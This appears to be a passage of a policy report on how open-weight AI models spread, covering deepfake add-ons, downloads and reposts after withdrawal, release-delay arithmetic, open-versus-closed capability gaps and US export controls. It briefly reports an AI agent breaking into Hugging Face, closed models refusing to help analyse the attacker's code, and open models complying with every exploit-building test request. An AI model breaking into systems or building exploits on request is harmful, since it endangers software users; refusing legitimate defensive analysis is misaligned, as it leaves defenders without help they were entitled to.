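The supply came from a fairly small group of 2,804 uploaders. One posted 975 models, and half posted one each. Hawkins and colleagues did not record the uploaders' countries, but the base models were European. Stable Diffusion comes from Britain's Stability AI and Flux from Germany's Black Forest Labs. An add-on might therefore depend on a German model, be hosted on an American website and run on a computer in Brazil, and no single government could reach all three. The number of new celebrity models jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, so a release in one country can quickly increase the supply of these tools everywhere.

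Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, studied demand on Civitai, where users can post "bounties", paid requests for a model or image. Of the 4,847 bounties they collected from October 2023 to January 2025, most asked for tools that let a generator produce things it could not make before, and 323 (7%) asked for depictions of real people. The second figure is probably an undercount, because the software that sorted the requests could not process the most explicit images and read only the text of those requests.

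Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies. Users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months, according to Kamachee and colleagues.

Civitai also hosts thousands of LoRA add-ons for video generators, and 404 Media's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine* reports that Wan 2.1 became popular with people who make AI pornography about a day after its release. But counting add-ons may soon miss much of this activity. Qwen3-TTS copies a voice from a three-second recording, so nobody has to train or share a file for that voice. H3 accepts up to nine reference images along with video and audio clips, and where a photograph can replace an add-on, sharing sites have no file to remove.

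### Lines that closed without a law

Alibaba stopped publishing its main video models without any government telling it to. Wan 2.5, released in September 2025, was available only as a hosted model, as were 2.6 and 2.7. AI Central reports that more than 100 developers supported a request for the weights of Wan 2.5, but Alibaba did not publish them. AI Productivity then reported that Alibaba had promised to keep opening new versions of Wan, but Wan 3.0 came out closed in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Alibaba launches Wan3.0, its 30-second video model, days after raising $10bn*. Alibaba seems to have closed the models to make money. Its quarterly profit had fallen by 75% while its capital spending rose by 75%, and it charges up to $12 a minute for Wan 3.0. It still publishes some specialised models, such as Wan-Dancer, which turns music into dance videos.

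This makes Wan a useful test of what happens when a leading supplier closes its models. Wan 2.2 and the add-ons people had made for it stayed on the hubs. In January 2026 Lightricks published the weights of LTX-2, which had started as a hosted model, and Aigazine's *Lightricks LTX-2 Tops Open Video Model Rankings* puts it ahead of Wan 2.2 on Artificial Analysis. H3 followed in July. The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model* reports that it took second place overall for text-to-video, closed models included. Judging by voters' preferences, users therefore waited at most ten months for an open model of similar quality to Wan 2.5. Within about a year, the lead in open video models passed from China to Israel and back to China.

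OpenAI did something similar with speech recognition. It had published every main version of Whisper, which remains available, but it offered the successors it introduced in March 2025 only as hosted models.

Stability AI had already found that users can keep using an older version. In November 2022 it filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Kamachee and colleagues found 186 models on Civitai tagged as sexual for that generation, compared with 37,075 for the unfiltered one before it. They take this as evidence that filtering works, and it did make version 2.0 much less useful for generating sexual images. But people who wanted such images kept using the older version. The next version, SDXL, appears to have dropped the filter and has 19,015 models tagged as sexual.

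MiniMax's H3 is only partly open. Anyone can download it, but MiniMax kept back the module that raises its resolution to 2K, and companies with revenue of $20 million or more may not use it commercially. The licence also excludes the European Union, Britain, South Korea and the United States, although people there can use the hosted version. In *Any License Question Ask here!*, MiniMax attributes the regional exclusion to unsettled rules on AI video and its copyright dispute with Hollywood studios, and says it is temporary. Users in those places can apply for a licence, but the form asks for a company name, which hobbyists do not have. One user there pointed out that nothing stops people in the excluded places from downloading H3, so the rule will mostly affect companies. Pika, an American company, presumably has MiniMax's permission for its version of H3.

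## How fast released models spread and whether they can be withdrawn

Kimi K3, a language model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had about 99,000 downloads the day after its weights came out and 2.45 million within a month. Moonshot has not tried to withdraw it. Other developers have deleted models they had published, and in the three cases below people kept using copies.

### Kimi K3's first month

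Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to the company's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, the model has 2.8 trillion weights and can take in a million tokens at once. For the first eleven days, people could use it only through Moonshot's own service. Liu and Zhang (2026) report in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions after 48-hour requested visit surge* that the company stopped taking new subscribers on 19 July because requests over the previous 48 hours had come close to its capacity.

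About seven hours before the release on 27 July, 1,821 people were waiting on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026), the Hugging Face page where the weights would appear. *月之暗面全栈开源Kimi K3，引爆全球开发者社区* (李, 2026) reports that nearly 3,700 were waiting half an hour before the release. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, then announced that K3 had gathered over 4,000 likes in 30 minutes, the fastest start in the site's history. People joined the queue by pressing a button marked "Like and Notify on release", so most of those likes probably came from people who had been waiting for hours, which weakens the record.

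Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the file is 1.56 terabytes. Downloading a complete copy at one gigabit per second takes about three and a half hours, so anyone with a good connection and enough disk space could have had one the same day.

*AI Trends 2026-07*, an automatically compiled list, recorded 99,214 downloads of K3 on 28 July, and the model page it links to showed 2.45 million by 21 August. Most of these cannot be complete copies. If they were, Hugging Face would have sent out 3.8 exabytes of a single model in under four weeks. The site counts a download when software requests certain small files, such as the model's configuration file, so a program checking for updates can add to the total. The number of people who have all of K3 is unknown and may be in the thousands.

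Few of them can run K3. It is a mixture-of-experts model that activates 16 of its 896 experts for each token, according to 华尔街见闻's *Kimi K3开放日*. This keeps the computation per token fairly low, but all the experts have to be in memory. K3 doesn't fit on a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which has about 1.1 terabytes of graphics memory.

K3 therefore reached most foreign users through companies that rent it out. According to 李, Nebius in the Netherlands, Baseten and Fireworks in the United States, and Huawei and Alibaba Cloud in China all said on the first day that they had the model working. The program vLLM, which many hosts use, supported it the same day. Because K3's design was new, the hosts had presumably been preparing since K3 was announced. Moonshot helped them by publishing a technical report and three pieces of its own software with the weights (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI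 Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*).

Volunteers also shrank K3 for smaller machines. The AI Wire reported that by mid-August llama.cpp, a free program that runs models on ordinary computers, had conversions of models with up to roughly 2.8 trillion weights. K3 was the only open model that size. The conversions couldn't save much space, because Moonshot's own file already uses only about four and a half bits per weight. Even at two bits per weight, K3 would take up 700 gigabytes.

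TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot had published a successor to K3 by early November. K3 had been the company's newest open flagship for a little over three months.

### DeepSeek R1 and a smaller model

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025. Microsoft added it to its cloud on 29 January and Amazon on 30 January. K3's first foreign hosts were smaller and more specialised companies, and some similar firms also hosted R1 within days, so comparing R1's ten days with K3's one overstates how much faster hosts have become.

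R1 reached people's own computers more easily than K3 did. It has 671 billion weights, but DeepSeek released six smaller models with it, built on Qwen and Llama and trained to imitate R1's answers. The smallest had 1.5 billion weights and ran on a laptop. Delangue said on 27 January, a week after the release, that developers had made more than 500 derivatives, with a total of 2.5 million downloads. Moonshot's page for K3 listed one planned version.

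R1 accounted for 2.8% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, more than any other model, according to Longpre and colleagues. Hugging Face credits the MIT licence for R1's popularity, because it let companies put R1 straight into their products and train other models on it. By November 2025 the American start-up Deep Cogito had fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, into what Hugging Face calls the leading American open-weight model of the time.

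| | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights published | 27 July 2026 | 20 January 2025 | 22 April 2026 |
| Number of weights | 2.8 trillion | 671 billion | 27 billion |
| Size of the original file | 1.56 terabytes | About 0.7 terabytes | About 54 gigabytes |
| Download time at one gigabit per second | 3.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 7 minutes |
| Early foreign use | American and Dutch hosts, same day | American cloud companies, 9 to 10 days | Singapore's national model, 27 days |

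Smaller models such as Qwen3.6-27B usually attract less news coverage but many more downloads. *Four weeks of open weights* gives download counts for 16 July 2026 of 1.14 million for a model with 35 billion weights and 11,800 for Tencent's Hy3, which has 299 billion. According to Praas and colleagues, Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion weights were downloaded more than 750 million times in 2025, the year after Alibaba released them.

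K3 is an exception to this pattern, probably because of its fame. Even so, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a small model released in August, soon overtook it in likes. Qwen3.8-27B had over 13,000 likes after a month, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a summary of the hub's autumn report. K3 had 10,900 after 25 days.

### Who makes the copies

Developers make very few of the versions that people run. The AI Wire counts 28,531 conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models into GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses, and Alibaba made 54 of them, or 0.2%. If Alibaba deleted those files, more than 28,000 would remain in other people's accounts.

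This copying continues even when there is no new release. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's finding that people added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of 2026. The total passed 170,000 by the end of November. Unsloth, which publishes compressed models and versions prepared for fine-tuning, was the third-largest source of derivatives on the site. AI agents also do some of the copying, and software that identified itself as an agent created about one in seven of all new repositories (the site's word for project folders) in September.

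Models on Hugging Face are also copied to other sites. China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, and many people there use hf-mirror, a mirror site that automatically copies Hugging Face's files and serves them from its own computers. Alibaba's ModelScope instead relies on developers and volunteers to upload models. If Hugging Face deletes a model, the version on ModelScope stays up until Alibaba removes it, either on request or by its own decision.

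People can also share a model without any hub. With BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer system, software cuts the file into small pieces, and everyone who downloads a piece offers it to others. A newcomer needs only a magnet link, a line of text containing a fingerprint of the file, which the software uses to find people who have the pieces. Meta announced its first LLaMA model on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied, but by 3 March someone had posted a torrent on the forum 4chan. That September, the French company Mistral released its first model by posting a magnet link itself.

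A file on BitTorrent becomes unavailable when nobody keeps sharing it. Many people will leave a 16-gigabyte file on their computer for years, but far fewer will keep one of 1.56 terabytes.

A hub could also use fingerprints to block uploads that are exact copies of deleted files. Quantising a model or changing a single weight produces a different fingerprint, so the hub would need another way to find derivatives, and it would have tens of thousands to check.

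### Which countries take up foreign models

Hugging Face reports that DeepSeek has spread widely in Southeast Asia and Africa, where companies want cheap, multilingual, open models. In January 2026, Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek had 89% of the market for AI assistants in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, and that people in Africa used it two to four times as much as people in other regions. Microsoft sells a competing product, but the pattern is plausible because American services are restricted or unavailable in several of the countries where DeepSeek's share is highest.

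These estimates mostly reflect use of DeepSeek's free app and website, which are hosted products, so they are poor evidence about who runs the weights. They are good evidence that people in Minsk or Havana will use a Chinese assistant when they cannot get an American one.

Scans of the internet give some evidence of where people run released models. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machine, sometimes leaves a computer open to requests from strangers. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys looked for such computers over 293 days and reported in January 2026 that they had found about 175,000 in 130 countries. China had a little over 30% of them, and the United States and Germany were also near the top. Llama, Qwen and Google's Gemma were the most common model families. About 23,000 of the computers accounted for most of the activity. The count leaves out everyone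 who set up the software securely, including most companies, so it represents hobbyists better than companies such as banks.

Some governments have built national models on foreign weights. AI Singapore, for example, adapted Qwen3.6-27B in 27 days. In the United Arab Emirates, a state-backed university in Abu Dhabi released the reasoning model K2 Think, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, in September 2025. (Its name is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2.) The university's Institute of Foundation Models then trained its own base model and used it for the next version, in January 2026. The Emirates had the money and chips to stop depending on Alibaba after a few months. Singapore, which has a smaller training budget, has instead switched between models developed by others.

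Releasing a national model does not guarantee that people will use it. The institute released K2-Horizon, with 375 billion weights, on 4 September 2026, the same day that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3. About a week later, Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* showed 1,200 downloads for K2-Horizon and 410,100 for GLM-5.3.

In 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the company wanted a model to help analyse the attacker's code. The leading closed models refused because of their safety training. According to The AI Wire, the team instead used a compressed copy of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers.

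### Models that hardly anyone uses

The AI Wire reports that 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face have been downloaded fewer than 200 times. In March, Hugging Face put the figure at about half. New uploads cannot explain the increase. The site grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million models, so even if every new model had fewer than 200 downloads, the share would have risen only to about 59%. The two reports must have counted differently. On either figure, a model can be available in every country and have almost no users.

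The most downloaded models tend to be old. No model from 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded by August, and 13 of those 25 date from 2022. Only one of the 25 is also among the 25 most liked.

A model with few downloads can still be heavily used. Tencent's Hy4 preview, which has 770 billion weights, was downloaded 6,400 times in about its first two weeks, while OpenRouter's customers were running 1.9 trillion tokens a day through it. GLM-5.3-Flash, released two days earlier, had similar traffic, at 1.8 trillion tokens a day, but 119 times as many downloads. Hosts sometimes offer a new model free for a few weeks, which can inflate token counts.

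Research is one field where open-weight models have clearly stayed in use. According to 凤凰网, papers that relied only on open-weight models outnumbered those using only closed ones by three to one in the latest editions of NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, the three main machine-learning conferences. Researchers need to be able to repeat an experiment later on exactly the same model, and a saved file allows that.

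### Stable Diffusion 1.5

The American company Runway published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022, and it became the base for thousands of other models. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, and recommended that model hubs stop distributing versions of the model that lacked safety measures. Runway deleted the model from Hugging Face at the end of August 2024 and did not explain why.

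Programs that fetched the model from Runway's page stopped working. Users posted copies within days, and software developers pointed their programs to the new address. By August 2025, two of these copies were among the ten most downloaded models created in the previous year. Longpre and colleagues attribute 2.4% of downloads to one and 1.1% to the other, which was labelled an archive. Their combined share of 3.5% was larger than R1's.

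This figure overstates how many people chose Stable Diffusion 1.5 that year. A re-upload gets a new creation date, so it falls within the one-year limit that Longpre and colleagues set to exclude automated traffic, and that traffic was counted again. But automated traffic is still a kind of use, and it shows that programs built on the model kept running with almost no disruption.

### WizardLM-2 and VibeVoice

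Microsoft researchers published the WizardLM-2 family of language models on 15 April 2024 and took it down within about a day. They explained that they had forgotten to test it for toxic output, a step the company requires before a release. Microsoft never put the models back, but people who had already downloaded the weights uploaded them again almost immediately. OpenRouter offered the largest version, which Microsoft had released under the Apache 2.0 licence, and kept it available long afterwards.

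Microsoft released the speech generator VibeVoice in late August 2025 and disabled its page on the code-sharing site GitHub on 5 September, saying it had discovered uses inconsistent with the model's stated purpose. The page later returned without the code for generating speech. Microsoft also removed the larger version from Hugging Face but left up the smaller one, which has 1.5 billion weights. Volunteers had kept the code and the larger weights, and the MIT licence allowed them to share both. Within days the complete system was available again under other names.

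Downloads of these copies are much harder to count than downloads of Stable Diffusion 1.5, because the copies are spread over many accounts and dozens of compressed versions, and no single figure covers them all.

### Why a day is too long

In all three cases, at least one person who had the file was willing to post it again. Suppose that *n* people have a complete copy and that each of them, independently, would repost it with probability *p*. The chance that it disappears from public view is

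(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one holder in 200 would repost a withdrawn model, a model with ten copies has a 95% chance of disappearing. With 100 copies the chance is 61%, and with 1,000 it is under 1%. People do not act independently, since one repost makes others unnecessary, but this does not change the chance that nobody reposts it. K3 had 99,214 recorded downloads the day after release. Even if only one in a hundred was a complete copy, an attempt by Moonshot to withdraw the model would almost certainly have failed at that reposting rate.

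By the same formula, an obscure model with a dozen downloads may well disappear for good once it is removed, and most models on Hugging Face are obscure. A developer who notices a mistake within minutes of release also has a reasonable chance of withdrawing the model.

### What removal does achieve

Deleting a popular model makes it less convenient to get. Tutorials and programs point to the original address, and some people who find it empty will give up or pick another model. Deletion also ends the developer's support. A company with a strict legal department may not want a copy from an anonymous account, even though the Apache and MIT licences remain valid for copies. This caution is sensible because whoever reposts a model can alter it first, and some older file formats for weights can carry malicious code.

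Removal probably works best for very small files that serve a narrow purpose. After Civitai's ban, users moved models of real people to Hugging Face, but only about one-seventh of the number of celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. Others may have gone to sites that nobody has searched. Someone who wants a fake of a particular actress needs that actress's file, and if nobody reposted it, they have to make a new one.

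Removal might also matter for very large models. If Moonshot deleted K3, thousands of people might still have the weights, but most users would depend on a handful of hosting companies. Those companies are easy to find and reach through legal channels, and they can stop offering a model within hours.

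## How much delay one country's restriction can cause

Suppose developers in countries A, B and C are working towards the same capability, such as finding and exploiting flaws in web browsers. Without restrictions, A's developer would publish weights with that capability in month 0, B's in month 7 and C's in month 10. If only A forbids publication, the capability first becomes openly available in month 7, when B's developer publishes. If only B forbids it, there is no delay, because A's developer still publishes in month 0.

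The formula in the opening section covered one restricted developer. To cover several countries, let *T*(*i*) be the month in which country *i* would release the capability if nobody restricted anything. Then

delay = (earliest *T*(*i*) among countries that allow release) − (earliest *T*(*i*) among all countries)

| Countries that forbid release | First release | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A | Month 7 | 7 months |
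| B, C, or both | Month 0 | None |
| A and C | Month 7 | 7 months |
| A and B | Month 10 | 10 months |

B's rule adds three months of delay if A also has a rule, and none otherwise, so B's government cannot tell how much delay its rule will cause without knowing what A will do. A licensing review that only postpones A's release can cause at most seven months of delay, however long the review takes.

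### Five developers who might release

Governments rarely know these dates in advance, or even which developers will publish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, modelled a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. All the members want what is best for everyone. Each estimates the action's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the action is in fact harmful, each member has some probability *p* of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one of *N* members acts is

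1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. If five developers each have an independent 20% chance of releasing a harmful model, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them releases it.

The table shows what happens as governments stop some of the five developers. Its last column gives the average time until the first release. If each developer releases at a random moment, after 20 months on average, the first release from *N* developers comes after 20/*N* months on average.

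| Developers still free to release | Chance of at least one release | Average wait for the first release |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 4 months |
| 4 | 59% | 5 months |
| 3 | 49% | 6.7 months |
| 2 | 36% | 10 months |
| 1 | 20% | 20 months |

Stopping one of five developers lowers the chance by 8 percentage points and adds a month of delay. Stopping four lowers the chance to 20%, and most of the gain comes from the later restrictions.

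The effect of a restriction depends heavily on which developer a government can stop. Suppose that one of five developers has a 60% chance of releasing a model and the other four have a 5% chance each. The chance of at least one release is 67%. Stopping the most likely developer to release cuts it to 19%, while stopping one of the others cuts it only to 66%.

Bostrom and colleagues concluded that obeying national law would only shift the problem to the level of countries, since the country that thinks best of the action is the one most likely to allow it. If the five developers instead agreed to release only when at least three were in favour, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 67% to about 6%. But such a rule requires the other parties' agreement, which a unilateral restriction lacks.

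This applies to harmful releases. When a release is beneficial, having many developers is an advantage, because only one of them has to see its value. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who acted against their peers' wishes, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures.

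That dispute does not settle whether a particular AI model should be released, but it shows that the arithmetic does not determine whether a release does more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues' model also omits commercial motives. A company that wins customers by publishing its weights will probably release more readily than the well-meaning group members they describe.

### Measuring the gap in months

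Most published measurements compare the best open models with the best closed ones, or the best Chinese models with the best American ones. The two comparisons are now nearly the same, because the leading open models are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI calculated how long it had been since the best model of any kind scored no higher than the best open model available that day. The average was four months.

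The estimated gap depends on what counts as "no better". Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the results. It counted an open model as level with an older model if the open one scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations, which is generous to open models. When it required a higher score outright, the average gap rose to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it was released on 20 April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, has 153.5. K2.6 was at least five months behind by the stricter test, but the margins of error overlap so much that the looser test may count the two as level.

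Another check is to convert the gap in scores into time. The best open models trailed by 8 points on average, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. At that rate, the frontier takes about seven months to rise 8 points.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *δ* for each task, such that the model solves the task with probability

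1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

One way to measure how far a Chinese model trails American ones is to find the American model that matches its ability and compare their release dates. In May 2026, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked only two months behind.

The choice of tests explains this difference. CAISI included tests that are not public, so developers could not have tuned their models to them. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, the two models were within three points of each other. The post *How far behind are open models?* found that, across 17 benchmarks, open models trailed by four to six months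 on public tests and by eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch AI says its own figure may be too low, both because open models do worse on private tests and because the leading closed laboratories do not release all their best models.

Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put GLM-5.2 six months behind overall and four months behind on cyberattack skills. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same skills in two ways. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier. On simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it matched a model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025.

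By October the best open model was GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed it six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills, so it isn't clear that the gap is still closing.

| Source | Models compared | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and best closed | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 |
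| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | 6 overall, 4 on cyber |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber only | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and best American | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |

Some widely quoted gaps are measured in scores or rankings rather than months, so they cannot go into the formula. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026 and said that the gap had "effectively closed". Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes Kimi K3 beating two of the newest American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in a ranking of front-end coding. The same difference in score can correspond to a few weeks or many months, depending on how fast models improve on that test.

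A lag of a few months can also hide a large difference on the hardest tasks. AISI and CAISI tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The most capable models turned an average of 20 of these flaws into attacks that could run any code on the victim's machine, while K3 produced no such attacks.

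scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, gives a sense of what the months mean in software engineering, where the length of task that models can handle doubles about every four months. At that pace, a model seven months ahead can handle tasks more than three times as long.

### Which gap belongs in the formula

These measurements track how long it takes before people can download a model as good as today's best closed ones. If American laboratories published their best models on the day they launched them, a ban on publishing would delay downloads of models that good by roughly four to eight months. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already keep their best models closed, so the ban would change nothing at the frontier unless one of them was planning to open a model.

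Restricting the weights that American companies do publish may well cause no delay. Lambert and Brand tracked the best open model from each region on two public rankings and found that China's has been ahead of America's since December 2024, though by less than its lead in downloads. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released on 5 August 2025, scores 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, while the May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1, which had already been on the hubs for ten weeks, scores 142.2. A rule that stopped OpenAI from publishing gpt-oss-120b would therefore not have delayed access to that level of capability. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues from similar evidence that closing American open models would not slow China and would send the world's users to Chinese ones.

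However, gpt-oss-120b has less than a fifth as many weights as R1. Someone with one server card could run it but not R1, so R1 was no substitute for them. The formula should define a capability to include the hardware it needs. Under that definition, restricting an efficient model can cause a delay even when a larger model with the same score is already available.

A restriction by China would work differently because China has the leading open models. The delay would last until someone elsewhere published an equally good one. American companies already have better models that they keep on their own servers. They could publish one at once, so the length of the delay would depend mostly on whether they saw a commercial reason to do so.

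### When followers depend on the leader

The formula assumes that no country's date depends on what the others do. Suppose instead that B's developer builds on A's published weights and would take five months longer without them. If A forbids publication, B arrives in month 12 instead of month 7. C, who works independently, still arrives in month 10, so restricting A now causes a delay of ten months instead of seven. The delay can last only until the first developer who doesn't depend on the leader arrives.

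There is some evidence of this kind of dependence. The earlier sections described Chinese laboratories that began with Meta's Llama and American ones that now build on Chinese models. Developers also use each other's methods. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 uses a modified version of a DeepSeek technique that reduces the computing needed to process long texts. Developers can also train a model on the answers of a better one. According to Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, DeepSeek used OpenAI's o1 in this way. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this kind of training may also explain why K3 did so badly on the hardest exploits. This is plausible, because American companies block many requests for exploits, which leaves few good answers to copy.

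In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Nathan Lambert gives a simpler explanation for Z.ai's results, which is that the company is very good at what it does and has been building this line of models since 2021. Both explanations can be partly true. The lag alone can't distinguish them, because a lab that copies the leader would trail by several months, as would one that is somewhat slower.

Which restriction would work depends on how followers depend on the leader. A ban on publishing weights stops followers from building on them, but they can still read technical papers and collect answers from the leader's hosted models. A government would have to restrict access to the hosted models too, as the United States briefly did in June 2026, to cut off those answers. Chip controls are meant to slow the followers' own training.

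Developers' judgements may also depend on each other, which has the opposite effect. Bostrom and colleagues assume that the five developers make independent errors. If all five instead relied on the same safety evaluation and always reached the same conclusion, the chance of a release would be 20% whether one or all five were free to release, so stopping one developer would not reduce it.

### Whether defenders use the time

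A delay of a few months helps only if people use the time. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models without safeguards.

Suppose a hospital group needs nine months to replace its vulnerable software. If it starts when closed models first show a dangerous capability, and comparable open weights come out seven months later, it is exposed for two months. If the weights come out immediately, it is exposed for nine. But if it doesn't start until the weights are out, it is exposed for nine months however long the release was delayed.

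The record so far is mixed. In June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington was slowing preparations. In August, Z.ai voluntarily delayed the general release of GLM-5.3. It gave only selected security partners access about three weeks earlier, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

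Three weeks is little time for companies that are slow to update their software. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment with GLM-5.3 on fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Software makers could prevent this particular attack by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them, but delaying the model's release does not do that for them.

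Delays also hurt defenders. Hugging Face relied on GLM-5.2 after the break-in described in the previous section, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated. He says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Papadatos's argument is stronger for hospitals, which rarely have staff who could set up such a model, while Delangue's is stronger for technology companies, which have those staff.

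### "Somebody else would have released it"

Developers who want to publish a model often argue that it adds little risk because similar ones are already available. Policy analysts call this added risk the marginal risk. Just Security's article on export controls explains that it is low if comparable open models exist or if the people concerned already have access to advanced closed ones. It is high if the model brings a new danger, such as help with designing biological weapons. It also depends on the user, since a government with its own strong models gains little from another country's release, while a small criminal group may gain a lot. Export law has a similar test, called foreign availability.

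The argument is sound for a single release. In the three-country example, B's release in month 7 adds hardly any risk because A already published in month 0.

But all five developers can make this argument. Each has a 20% chance of releasing the model, so each can truthfully say there is a 59% chance that at least one of the others will. The model certainly comes out if they all accept this as a reason to go ahead, whereas it would stay unreleased if they all held back.

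The baseline for this argument also changes with each release, because each new model is compared with the newest open one. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and agreed to every request to build exploits in CAISI's ten test tasks. Six weeks later, Moonshot could have cited it to argue that K3, which did not refuse such work either, was nothing new. But K3 scored 32% on the browser test, against 24% for GLM-5.2. In one of ten attempts, it also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which only closed models had done before. Over a year, such increases could add up to a large change, even if no model was much more dangerous than the one before.

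Comparisons with closed models are weaker still, because their providers keep control over how people use them. A substitute makes a new open release harmless only if the substitute is equally free of such control.

Regulators could avoid this resetting by comparing each model with a fixed standard, such as what an attacker could do with the open models available on a particular date, or by banning the publication of models above a set level of capability. A country that adopts such a limit alone still delays the spread of a capability at most until someone else releases a comparable model, plus any time that its followers lose, and it bears all of the harm to its own developers.

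## United States export controls on AI models

If the US government wanted to stop American companies from publishing weights, it would probably start with export law, which the Commerce Department already uses to keep advanced chips from China. The current rules would do little to prevent this, because anyone may post a model's weights on a public website without an export licence. The only export control on AI models that a company has had to obey came in June 2026 and applied to two hosted models.

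### What counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the regulations cover everything in the United States, everything of American origin wherever it is, and some foreign goods made with American parts or technology. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what, and most ordinary goods can go to most countries without one.

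An export is any shipment or transmission out of the country, so a company that emails unpublished weights to its Toronto office has exported them. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a French engineer on a work visa, that also counts as an export to France, called a "deemed export", and may require a licence. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, this rule doesn't apply to permanent residents of the United States or people with protected status, such as refugees.

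Model weights are neither source code, which programmers write and read, nor object code, which machines run. The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code. When the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote a control for weights in January 2025, it classed them as technology, meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a product.

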